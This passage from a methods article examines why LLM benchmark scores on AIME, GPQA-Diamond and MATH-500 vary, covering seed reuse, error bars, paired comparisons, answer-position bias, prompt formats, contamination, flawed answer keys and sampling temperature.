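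The averages of 16 runs with the same seed therefore varied almost as much as single runs do. On AIME 2024 they ranged from 18.3% to 36.7% across seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. With 16 independent runs, the standard deviation would have been 1.5 points. Averaging 16 runs with one seed reduced the spread only as much as averaging about one and a half independent runs would have.

Runs can differ visibly without being independent. The 14B model's average was still changing near the end of the series in 44 of 48 cases, presumably because of rounding. Yet its sixteen-run averages on AIME 2024 ranged from 58.1% to 76.2%, a far wider range than independent runs would produce.

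Setting a seed helps others reproduce a result, but it causes a problem when every run restarts the same sequence of random numbers. Gkountouras and colleagues set one seed for each evaluation and drew 32 samples per question under it. Their averages varied as much as averages of 32 independent samples should, so the samples evidently used different random numbers.

A similar problem seems to have affected the noise baseline in *Evaluation is All You Need*. The researchers repeated their 64-run evaluation with identical settings and judged other effects against the change in the average. On AIME 2024, the change was 0.0 points for 18 of 20 models. Two independent averages of 64 runs should typically differ by about a point, so most of the repeats almost certainly reused the same random numbers, although the paper describes the seeds as newly generated for each inference. So an effect of one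 or two points can exceed this baseline and still be ordinary noise.

### Choosing the number of runs

The number of runs needed for a given precision follows from the standard deviation of a single run:

N = (z × s / ε)²

Here s is the standard deviation, ε is the acceptable error, and z depends on the confidence level (1.645 for 90%). With s = 5.86 and ε = 1 point, N is 93. Halving the acceptable error would take four times as many runs.

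Nobody knows s in advance, so *Evaluation is All You Need* proposes an iterative rule. The evaluator does a first batch of runs, estimates s from them and calculates N, the number of runs required. If fewer than N runs have been done, the evaluator does the remaining runs, then estimates s from all of them and recalculates N. This repeats until at least N runs have been done.

With 64 initial runs and a target of one point at 90% confidence, the rule gave 73 to 116 runs for the four DeepSeek models on AIME 2024, 69 to 94 on AIME 2025, and 14 to 28 on GPQA-Diamond. GPQA-Diamond needs fewer runs but can require more answers in total. For the 1.5B model, 26 runs of GPQA-Diamond take 5,148 answers, compared with 2,790 for 93 runs of AIME.

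The rule gave an estimate of 29.1% for the 1.5B model on AIME 2024, plus or minus one point, which excludes the earlier 64-run average of 31.2%. Three of the eight earlier AIME averages fell outside their new intervals. The paper cites these misses as evidence that the right N depends on the model and the test. It does, because s differs between models and tests, but the misses are weak evidence for this. The earlier averages also had random error, so about 30% of them should differ from the new estimates by more than a point.

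The rule ignores question-selection error. Its "plus or minus one point" applies to the model's score on the test's thirty questions, not to its score on thirty others. Most of the extra runs do little to improve an estimate of that second score. Going from 10 runs to 93 reduces the 1.5B model's total error on AIME 2024 only from 6.4 points to 6.1. Miller suggests adding runs only until sampling noise is small compared with the variation between questions.

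### Error bars for a single score

Miller's standard error covers both kinds of chance. The evaluator first averages the k answers to each question, giving a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, and then calculates

standard error = standard deviation of the sᵢ / √n

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. For a single run, where every sᵢ is 0 or 1, the standard error is approximately √(m(1 − m)/n).

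That shortcut gives too small a standard error if all k × n answers are counted as separate questions, because repeated answers to one problem do not show how the model would handle a different one. The 64 runs of the DeepSeek model produced 1,920 answers. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 points, but the correct figure is about 6.2.

Miller also does not recommend lowering the temperature to make a score steadier. At temperature 0, the model gives one fixed answer to each question, so its success rate pᵢ on each question becomes 0 or 1. In an example with true-or-false questions whose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this eliminates the sampling noise but triples var(pᵢ), from 1/12 to 1/4. Repeated sampling could have averaged away the original noise, but it cannot reduce the error added through the choice of questions. A lower temperature can also change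 the average score.

These intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that thirty questions, or even a hundred, are too few. They simulated tests for models whose true accuracy they had set, and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, also contained it too rarely on small tests.

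The formula fails most visibly near 0% and 100%. If a model answers all 30 AIME questions correctly, the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it answers 29 correctly, the interval runs from 90% to 103%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives that stay between 0% and 100%. One is the Wilson interval, which gives 83% to 99% for 29 correct answers and 89% to 100% for 30. The other is a Bayesian interval, which initially treats every accuracy as equally likely. After r right and w wrong answers, the model's accuracy follows a Beta(1 + r, 1 + w) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of it.

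The choice of formula matters less for scores in the middle of the range. With 9 correct answers out of 30, the usual interval is 14% to 46% and the Wilson interval is 17% to 48%. Both are more than 30 points wide, and leaving out question selection altogether is a much larger mistake than picking the wrong formula. The choice of formula does matter in practice for the best current models, which score above 95%.

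The simple Wilson and Bayesian formulas assume one right-or-wrong answer per question, so they do not directly apply to an average of several runs. *Don't Pass@k*, by Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, offers a Bayesian method for repeated trials. It replaces avg@k with an estimate of the model's underlying success probability and an interval around that estimate. The method can also handle outcomes beyond right and wrong, and it includes a rule for deciding when two models differ.

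### Comparing two models on the same questions

Error bars on each model's score can make the difference between two models look less certain than it is. The 7B DeepSeek model scored 14.4 points lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, and the 14B model scored 17.2 points lower. The gap between them changed by only 2.8 points, from 14.8 to 12.0, because the 2025 exam was harder for both.

A paired comparison makes use of this. Instead of comparing two averages, the evaluator subtracts one model's success rate from the other's on each question and looks at how much the differences vary. Suppose an old and a new model have these long-run success rates on five questions:

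| Question | Old model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.50 | +0.08 |

The new model is better by 8 points. If we treat the two models' scores as unrelated, the difference has a standard error of 25 points, almost all of it because some questions are harder than others. But the gap between the models is nearly the same on every question, so the standard error of the paired differences is only 2 points. Five questions are too few for a serious test, but pairing reduces the standard error in the same way with thirty.

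The gain depends on how strongly the two models' results correlate across questions. If r is that correlation and SE_A and SE_B are the two standard errors, the paired standard error is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

Two models have a high r when the same questions are hard for both. This is especially likely when one model is a further-trained version of the other, as in most papers about training methods.

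When each model is run only once, the comparison depends on the questions that one model solves and the other misses. If the new model solves four problems that the old one missed, and misses two that the old one solved, it leads by two questions, or 6.7 points on AIME. If each of those six questions were equally likely to favor either model, the new model would win at least four of them 34% of the time.

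Gkountouras and colleagues applied pairing to CANON, a method that trains a model on its own majority answers without an answer key. They used a paired bootstrap: draw thirty questions at random from the thirty on the test, allowing repeats, calculate the difference between the models on that draw, and do this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. After training on problems from another contest, the model had gained the following:

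| Test | Gain in avg@32 (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +7.0 | +3.3 to +11.0 |
| AIME 2025 | +2.5 | −1.9 to +6.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | +5.0 | +2.8 to +7.2 |

Without pairing, the 7-point gain on AIME 2024 could not have been distinguished from chance. If each score had a question-selection error of about 6 points, as DeepSeek's models did, the interval for the difference would extend 17 points either way. Pairing narrows it to about 4 points either way. The gain on AIME 2025 might be zero, and on 29 problems from the 2026 exam the trained model was ahead by only one point. Pooling the 2024 and 2025 exams gives a gain of 4.7 points, with an interval from 2.0 to 7.7, which summarizes the training's effect better than the 7.0 from one exam.

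Bootstrap intervals from thirty questions are probably slightly too narrow, given the results of Bowyer and colleagues. This hardly affects the 7-point gain, but it matters for CANON's 2.8-point lead over a competing method on AIME 2024, because the interval for that lead, 0.5 to 5.7, only just excludes zero.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also compared each model with the one it was trained from, question by question. They averaged each model's results on each question over all seeds, then tested whether the newer model scored systematically higher. They used a t-test, which assumes roughly bell-shaped averages, and a Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences. They called an improvement significant only if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 1% of the time. These tests need results for each question, so a reader who has only the averages from two papers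 cannot run them.

The same quantities show in advance how small a difference a test can detect. Miller gives a formula for the smallest true difference that a paired comparison will detect 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

δ = 2.8 × √((ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/k) / n)

In this formula, ω² is the variance of the true differences between the models across questions, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average sampling variances of a single answer from each model. For a test the size of GPQA-Diamond (198 questions), Miller calculates that going from one run to ten lowers δ from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller mistakenly uses 1/9 for ω², though the stated assumptions (success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models) give 1/12. With that value, δ falls from 12.9 points to 6.8.

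With thirty questions and the same assumptions, the smallest difference that a comparison can reliably detect is 33 points for one run, 17 for ten, and 15 for an unlimited number. Comparisons between closely related models can detect smaller differences. The interval for CANON's gain on AIME 2024 implies that the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 5.5 points. Many reported gains on AIME are smaller than that.

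### Accuracy on the test and on questions like it

Whether an error bar should include question-selection error depends on what the score is meant to describe. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), published by the US standards agency NIST. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to them.

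The estimate can be the same for benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but the uncertainty differs. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, illustrates this with GPQA-Diamond. The usual standard error gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy, but that interval is much too wide for benchmark accuracy because it includes variation between questions, and the benchmark's questions are fixed. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One model in such a pair is better at these 198 questions but may not be better at graduate-level science questions in general.

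Keller and colleagues also use generalized linear mixed models to get narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. In its simplest form, such a model gives each language model an ability a and each question a difficulty d, and sets the probability p of a correct answer by

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

A language model with ability 0 has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 1. At ability 1, these chances are 73% and 50%. The statistical model treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve that represents the wider pool of questions. It estimates abilities and difficulties together from the results of many language models, so each difficulty estimate uses far more data than a single language model could supply.

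They tried this on 22 commercial language models with GPQA-Diamond and two other tests. The accuracy estimates were similar to simple averages, but the intervals were narrower. The method requires more assumptions, for example that a question's difficulty is the same for every language model. Evaluators can check some of these against the data. An AIME exam has only thirty questions, which give little information about the shape of the distribution that the difficulties are drawn from, so the method is easier to defend on GPQA-Diamond.

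The fitted difficulties also show that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 language models, and that the difficulty labels assigned by the question writers were only weakly related to the estimated difficulty. The method can also split the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two tasks from another test, BIG-Bench Hard. Their results varied more from one question to the next on word problems about small tables, and were less consistent on the same question when the task was to judge whether logical arguments were valid. Repeating the test would therefore make the average more precise mainly for the logic task, while adding questions would help the table task more.

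## Versions of the test questions and prompts

The error calculations so far assume that two models were given the same questions in the same form, which is often not true between papers. "AIME" can mean one year's exam or several years pooled, and "GPQA" can mean 198 questions or 448. Some files of an exam include the diagrams and others leave them out, and evaluators add their own instructions to every question.

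### Exam years and subsets

DeepSeek's 7B model averages 54.4% on AIME 2024 and 40.0% on AIME 2025. An evaluator who pools the two exams, as Vals AI does, would report 47.2%. All three are correct AIME scores, and they differ by more than most training gains reported in papers.

Pooling four years of exams, or about 120 problems, halves the question-selection error of a single year. Zhu and colleagues pooled the 2022 to 2025 exams, but used the pool only to study their models' internal activations and reported AIME scores by year. The number of problems used can differ even for a single year's exam. The CANON experiments used 29 problems from the 2026 exam, while AliceAI's 96.7% is based on 30.

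There is no fixed conversion between scores on GPQA's main set and its Diamond subset, because the two differ in more than size. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), Diamond keeps only the questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. One of GPQA's creators wrote on an NYU blog that a question could also qualify if one expert was right and the other made a clear mistake. Removing questions that a well-read outsider could answer should lower a model's score, while removing questions with doubtful answer keys should raise a strong model's score.

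Scores on GPQA's main set of 448 questions are less noisy than scores on the 198 questions in Diamond. For a model that scores near 33%, as Qwen2.5-7B did in Zhu and colleagues' single run on the main set, the standard error of one run is 2.2 points on the main set and 3.3 points on Diamond.

The 65% expert score that often accompanies Diamond results was measured on all the questions collected for GPQA, before any filtering. Diamond consists largely of questions that experts got right, so a model that scores 70% on Diamond has not outperformed the experts.

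### Copies of the AIME file

People who typed up the AIME exams either left the diagrams out or rewrote them as drawing code, which a text-only model can read. *Evaluation is All You Need* compares three public files for each exam.

| Exam | File | Diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | simplescaling/aime24_figures | drawing code (Asymptote) |
| AIME 2024 | simplescaling/aime24_nofigures | left out if judged irrelevant to the solution |
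| AIME 2024 | HuggingFaceH4/aime_2024 | none |
| AIME 2025 | simplescaling/aime25_figures | drawing code (Asymptote) |
| AIME 2025 | simplescaling/aime25_nofigures | left out if judged irrelevant to the solution |
| AIME 2025 | yentinglin/aime_2025 | drawing code (TikZ) |

One 2024 problem depends on its diagram. Eight circles of radius 34 touch one another in sequence, and two of them touch sides AB and BC of a triangle. The same arrangement works with 2,024 circles of radius 1, and the solver must find the radius of the triangle's inscribed circle. The drawing code puts all eight circles in a row along BC, with the first touching AB and the last touching AC. The text never mentions AC, but the solver needs to know that the last circle touches it to reach the answer, 192/5. The other two 2024 files omit the drawing. Vals AI omits diagrams because it considers the text sufficient, but for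 this problem the solver would have to guess the arrangement.

In one 2025 problem, the solver counts the ways to color the twelve segments of a two-by-two grid so that every small square has two red and two blue sides. The diagram isn't needed to solve it. The Asymptote version shows one valid coloring, but the TikZ code in the third file, as printed in the paper's appendix, draws every segment in red, so its example breaks the problem's rule.

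The researchers ran 20 models 64 times on each file. Using the file without Asymptote figures changed scores by 0.3 to 2.4 points on AIME 2024 and by 0.8 to 3.9 points on AIME 2025. The median changes, about 1.4 and 1.6 points, are not much larger than chance would produce between averages of 64 runs. But models usually scored higher with the figures, and chance would not produce such a consistent pattern.

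The 3.9-point shift for DeepSeek's 32B model is probably too high. It averaged 56.6% on the file with figures, but the paper's later, more reliable estimate from 90 runs was 53.9%. If the model scored lower on the other file, as was usual, it scored 52.7%, only about a point below the 90-run estimate. The 14B model's shift of 3.3 points is more credible, since its two estimates (52.0% and 51.7%) agree. A shift of that size would result if the model became 25 percentage points less likely to solve each of four problems with diagrams.

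### The position of the correct answer in GPQA-Diamond

GPQA's source file lists the correct answer first for every question, as *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) notes. Evaluators choose the order in which a model sees the options, and if they keep the file's order, the correct answer is A on all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions. Some open-source harnesses keep that order by default, and *Evaluation is All You Need* used it as the control condition in an experiment on answer position.

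| Condition | Letters, from top to bottom | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A, B, C, D | always A |
| Moved | A, B, C, D | always B, always C or always D |
| Relabelled | B, A, C, D or C, A, B, D or D, A, B, C | always at the top, so its letter is B, C or D |
| Random | A, B, C, D | at a random position |

Moving the correct answer away from A changed scores by 1.1 to 12.4 points, and by more than 5 points for 12 of the 20 models. Relabelling changed them by 5.0 to 16.0 points. Averages of 64 runs on GPQA-Diamond typically differ by about half a point by chance, so nearly all of these shifts are too large to be due to chance. The control condition gave higher scores than any of the moved positions and, for most models, higher scores than random placement.

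A model that tends to guess A could produce this pattern. Suppose a model works out the answer to 30% of the questions and guesses on the rest, choosing A for 35% of its guesses. If the correct answer is always A, the model scores 30 + 0.35 × 70 = 54.5%. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, it scores 47.5%.

The researchers suggest instead that models do better when the correct option comes directly after the question. That can't be the whole explanation, because the scores still changed when the options were relabelled and the correct option stayed in that position. Either the letter itself matters or the unusual order of letters confuses the models.

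With the correct answer always at A, the paper's control score for the 1.5B model is 40.3%, compared with DeepSeek's published 33.8%. A group that trained this model further and tested it the same way could report a gain of 6.5 points over DeepSeek's score even if the training had no effect.

The paper shows the scores for random placement only in a chart, but its other numbers allow an estimate of how much of the gap is due to answer position. Random placement leaves the correct answer at A for about a quarter of the questions, so the expected drop is three quarters of the average shift from moving the answer to B, C or D. The appendix gives only one shift per model, apparently the largest of the three, so the last column of the table is an upper limit. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

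| DeepSeek model | A always correct | DeepSeek's score | Gap | Shift from moving the answer | Most that random placement explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 40.3 | 33.8 | 6.5 | 8.6 | 6.5 |
| 7B | 54.7 | 49.1 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| 14B | 61.3 | 59.1 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 32B | 67.4 | 62.1 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 4.6 |

If DeepSeek spread the correct answers evenly among the answer letters, answer position could explain the whole gap for the 1.5B and 14B models, but at most about three quarters of it for the 7B model and seven eighths for the 32B. The 7B model's remaining 1.5 points are more than sampling noise would usually produce, so the prompt, the grader or some other part of the procedure probably differed too.

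*Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) reports that shuffling the options in six medical question sets changed the average scores of DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-7B by less than a point. This need not contradict the results above, because the study compared the shuffled options with each question's original order. Exam writers usually spread the correct answers over the letters, and if they did so here, shuffling should have little effect, whereas it matters far more when every correct answer starts at A.

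*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports that people who saw GPQA-Diamond answer options in the file's order chose the first option 38.2% of the time, compared with 20.9% on other tests with randomized options. The paper treats the difference as a possible position bias. But the first option was always correct, so 38.2% was also the participants' accuracy, close to the 34% that non-experts scored when GPQA's creators tested them. The comparison can't separate a preference for the first option from knowledge of the answer.

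Shuffling the answer options takes no extra effort and ensures that a model biased toward one position, such as A, gains nothing from that bias on average. *The Metanym Game* (2026) shuffled the four options when it tested twelve commercial models on GPQA-Diamond in June.

### The wording of the prompt

Besides the question and answer options, a GPQA-Diamond prompt needs little more than a sentence or two of instructions. A newsletter post from Epoch AI compares the prompt templates in four public evaluation programs.

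| Program | Opening | Instruction for the answer | Asks for step-by-step thinking | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | "What is the correct answer to this question:" | none | yes | 0 (for models reached through an API) |
| simple-evals (OpenAI) | "Answer the following multiple choice question." | last line must be "Answer:" and a letter | yes | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | the question itself | "Express your final answer as the corresponding option" | no | 1.0 |
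| openbench (Groq) | "Answer the following multiple choice question." | last line must be "Answer:" and a letter | no | 0.5 |

Two of these programs come from the same company but differ in wording, temperature and whether the prompt includes an instruction to think step by step. Individual papers add more versions; for example, Zhu and colleagues asked for the answer letter in a \boxed{} command, as in their AIME prompt.

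Even the same program can give different models different prompts. Simple-evals chooses the system message, a general instruction placed before the conversation, according to the model. OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 get "You are a helpful assistant", Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet get a much longer text, and reasoning models get none. When two models get different system messages, a difference between their scores reflects the messages as well as the models, though developers might defend this as testing each model the way its users encounter it.

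Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, on GPQA-Diamond at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. Repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much.

Epoch AI concludes that the prompt usually has little effect on modern reasoning models in simple tests like this one, though it had more effect in the past. The trial is evidence against a large effect, but it could easily have missed an effect of two or three points, which is more than the gap between many neighboring models in a ranking. It also varied temperature along with wording, so it doesn't separate their effects.

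Epoch AI also found that developers' published GPQA-Diamond scores match independent runs, and it keeps a comparison of the two on its website. Evaluators have evidently reached similar results despite using different wording. The 6.5-point gap for DeepSeek's 1.5B model is consistent with this, because it comes mostly or entirely from where the harness put the correct answer. A tendency to guess A matters most for a model that often guesses.

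For AIME, *Evaluation is All You Need* compared scores with the instruction to think step by step and box the answer placed before or after the question. Moving the instruction changed the four DeepSeek models' scores by two points or less. Across all 20 models, the largest change was 3.0 points, for ZR1-1.5B on AIME 2024.

These shifts are about what chance would produce. If the placement of the instruction had no effect, two averages of 64 runs on AIME 2024 would differ by a median of roughly 0.7 points, which is the median the researchers found. Across 40 comparisons on the two exams, we would also expect one shift of about 2.5 points. The paper reports that scores are generally better with the instruction after the question, but any such advantage is too small to explain the gaps between published scores.

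### Chat templates

Leaving out the chat template lowers scores more than rewording the instruction does. Without the template's special tokens, the prompt is plain text, with nothing to mark where the user's question ends and the model's answer should begin.

Hochlehnert and colleagues compared three prompt formats on AIME 2024 and other math tests: a math-specific instruction inside the model's chat template, the chat template with only the question, and the question alone. Models trained to follow instructions did best with both the instruction and the template, and their scores dropped consistently without the template.

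Each developer uses its own tokens, so sending the same text to every model would favor the one whose format it matched. Treating models equally means giving each its own format, as Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend, so evaluators have to get each format right. In the appendix, the math-specific template puts the question in the model's turn, inside the section meant for its working, instead of in the user's turn. This is probably an error in the table and not what the program sent, but a reader who copied the template would be running a different test.

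Hochlehnert and colleagues note, however, that some base models, including Qwen2.5-Math, may do better without any template. In their evaluation, the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 3.3% on MATH-500, while the version trained to follow instructions scored 57.5% and the 7B base model scored 64.6%. The 1.5B base model probably had trouble with the format as well as being weaker at math.

This makes gains over a base model hard to interpret. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 51.7% to 73.5% on MATH-500 in the same evaluation. Part of that gain may come from learning to answer in the expected form. Testing the base model in several formats and using its best score as the baseline would show how much of the gain does.

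Prompt format matters most for base models and for chat models tested without their chat template. For a reasoning model tested in its own template, rewording the prompt changes the score by a few points at most.

### Questions in the training data

A comparison is unfair if one model was trained on the test questions, even when the files and prompts are identical. The problems and worked solutions of the MATH dataset have been public since 2021, and AIME problems appear online soon after each exam. A model trained on them can score well partly by reproducing memorized answers.

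A lower score on a newer exam is weak evidence of this, because the newer exam may be harder. Hochlehnert and colleagues describe AIME 2025 as more challenging than AIME 2024, and nearly all of their models scored lower on it. Comparing a training method's gain over its starting model on each exam is more informative, since a harder exam affects both models. This table shows those gains in percentage points, calculated from the paper's averages over ten runs.

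| Trained model | Starting model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| FastCuRL | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | +7.6 | +4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| OpenThinker-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +18.2 | +18.7 |

LIMR and Oat-Zero-7B lost their entire advantage on the newer exam, while DeepScaleR and OpenThinker-7B kept theirs. Hochlehnert and colleagues call the losses overfitting, but the average scores can't distinguish between several possible explanations. Training may have strengthened answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already partly memorized. The developers may have chosen settings or saved versions that did well on AIME 2024, which would raise the 2024 score without any exposure to the questions. A difficult exam can also hide a real gain, because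 a small model can solve few of the problems.

The base Qwen2.5-Math-7B model scored 20.7% on AIME 2024, five points above its instruction-tuned version, but 8.7% on AIME 2025, two points below that version. The base model may have memorized some of the 2024 problems, but each exam has only thirty questions, so a different mix of topics could also explain the reversal.

MATH-500 has no later edition that would allow the same check. Its problems had been public for three years when the Qwen2.5 models appeared in 2024, so those models may have been trained on them.

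Many papers on small reasoning models start from a Qwen2.5 model, so any exposure to the test questions during Qwen2.5's training would affect a large share of published MATH-500 scores. Comparing two models trained from the same Qwen2.5 base is less of a problem, because any exposure would be the same for both. It is riskier to compare either with a model from another family, or to treat a gain on MATH-500 as proof that training taught new mathematics.

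### Wrong answer keys

GPQA's creators expected some of its answers to be wrong. In the post on the NYU blog, one of them estimates the error rate from how often experts agreed with the question writers. Expert validators gave the writer's answer 65% of the time. In about a quarter of the disagreements, the validator's comments showed that they had made a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the rate to 74%, which leaves up to 26% of all the collected questions in doubt.

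Diamond should have far fewer flawed questions because its filter is stricter. An expert could still have agreed with a question's writer for a wrong reason, so the author estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are objectively correct, and guesses that the true figure is near the top of that range.

*FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of flawed and correct solutions, gives a later and narrower estimate of how many Diamond questions are unreliable. Twenty expert validators, 17 of them with doctorates in relevant fields, worked through the questions. The paper marks seven of the 198 (3.5%) as unreliable because these experts disagreed with the question writers. For several of the seven, one of GPQA's original validators had already expressed doubt.

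*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for wrong answer keys using only models' answers and the same kind of ability and difficulty statistics that Keller and colleagues applied. A question is suspicious if weak models answer almost at random while strong models agree on an option that the key marks wrong. The method flagged six of 165 Diamond questions, or 3.6%. The keys for these questions may still be correct, because GPQA's writers designed plausible wrong options to attract people without the right expertise, and strong models may be choosing those options.

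If seven of GPQA Diamond's 198 answer keys are wrong, a solver who answered every question correctly would score 191, or 96.5%. GPT-6 Astra scores almost exactly that on Artificial Analysis, at 96.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, which the company no longer updates with new models. It scores 95.45%, or nine questions wrong, a quarter of a point ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the questions these models miss could have wrong keys.

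A solver can sometimes get credit for a question with a bad answer key by predicting the answer its writer intended, so bad keys don't strictly limit scores. The GPQA author describes a quantum physics question with a mistake in one of its formulas. A physicist who spotted the mistake could still identify the intended answer, because it was the only option that met the necessary conditions. The author argues that as scores approach the share of sound questions, further gains increasingly come from anticipating the question writers' mistakes.

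## Temperature, output length and other generation settings

Two evaluators with the same question file, prompt and answer key can still get different scores from one model if they choose different settings for the randomness of its output, the maximum output length or, for many current models, the amount of reasoning before the answer. The published AIME scores discussed earlier came from runs with temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and output limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens.

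### How temperature and top-p change the next token

Suppose a model is partway through a solution and the possible next tokens are "so", "wait" and "but", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax formula turns each score zᵢ into a probability:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.6 gives 3.33, 1.67 and 0. Their exponentials are 28.0, 5.3 and 1, which add up to 34.3, so the probabilities are 81.7%, 15.4% and 2.9%.

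The sampler next applies top-p with a cutoff of 0.95. It keeps "so" and "wait", whose probabilities together reach the cutoff, and drops "but". It then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, as Athmaram and colleagues describe.

| Temperature | "so" | "wait" | "but" | After top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96.4% | 3.4% | 0.1% | "so" 100% |
| 0.6 | 81.7% | 15.4% | 2.9% | "so" 84.1%, "wait" 15.9% |
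| 1.0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | no change |

At a lower temperature, the same top-p value removes more tokens. At 0.3, "so" is the only token that passes the cutoff, and the sampler picks it every time, as greedy decoding would.

Most tokens in a response are nearly certain at any of these temperatures, so the settings matter at the minority of steps where the model is unsure. If a long response contained 100 steps like this one, a model sampled without top-p would choose a token other than the most likely one about 4 times at temperature 0.3, 18 times at 0.6 and 34 times at 1.0. Any of those choices can lead to a different solution.

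### Why greedy decoding can trap a reasoning model

When a model reasons at length, always taking the most likely token often leads to a loop, in which the model repeats the same text until it hits the output limit. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on AIME 2024 and 2025 at six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 words or tokens appeared in it at least 20 times.

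| Model | Responses that loop at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

Looping became rarer as the temperature rose. On GPQA-Diamond, too, smaller models looped more than larger ones.

One AIME 2025 problem is to find the probability that, when twelve letters are paired at random into six two-letter words, the alphabetically last word contains G. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B correctly counted the possible pairings, then kept restating that each word is a sorted pair. It was trained on solutions from QwQ-32B, which continued from the same point without getting stuck, also under greedy decoding.

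Pipis and colleagues attribute this repetition to a gap in what the smaller model learned. Suppose the larger model takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. The smaller model can't distinguish the correct step from four other plausible ones, so it gives each of the five a probability of 14%. Restating the fact is easy to learn, so its probability stays at 30%. Greedy decoding picks the most probable option, so the model restates the fact, makes no progress, and restates it again. With sampling at temperature 1, it would try one of the five steps 70% of the time.

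They reproduced this in small models trained on an artificial path-finding task, where they found that a model can also loop by repeating a slight misjudgment whenever a similar decision comes up. The traces from real models look similar, but this is weaker evidence of what causes their loops. Raising the temperature reduces looping but doesn't teach the model what it failed to learn, and the smaller models still wrote longer solutions than their teacher.

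A looping response usually doesn't reach a final answer, so it is marked wrong. The score falls by less than the loop rate, though, because loops are more common on problems the model would often have missed anyway. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. Phi-4-reasoning, by contrast, often gave its answer before it began repeating phrases such as "We'll produce answer in plain text", so its score at temperature 0 would depend on whether the grader credits an answer given before the cutoff.

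*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that loops can lower accuracy. It tested Qwen3-32B compressed to two bits per weight, which makes loops more likely. Switching from greedy decoding to a temperature of 0.6 reduced looping from 28.8% to 18.0% of responses and raised accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%. A compressed 8B model looped in almost every response at both temperatures, and its accuracy stayed at 16–17%.

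### How far the settings move a score

Hochlehnert and colleagues varied temperature and top-p for nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, testing them on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, an easier contest. They tried eleven temperatures from 0 to 1 with top-p at 0.9, and eleven top-p values from 0 to 1 with temperature at 0.8. A model's score varied by up to 15 points across temperatures and up to 8 points across top-p values.

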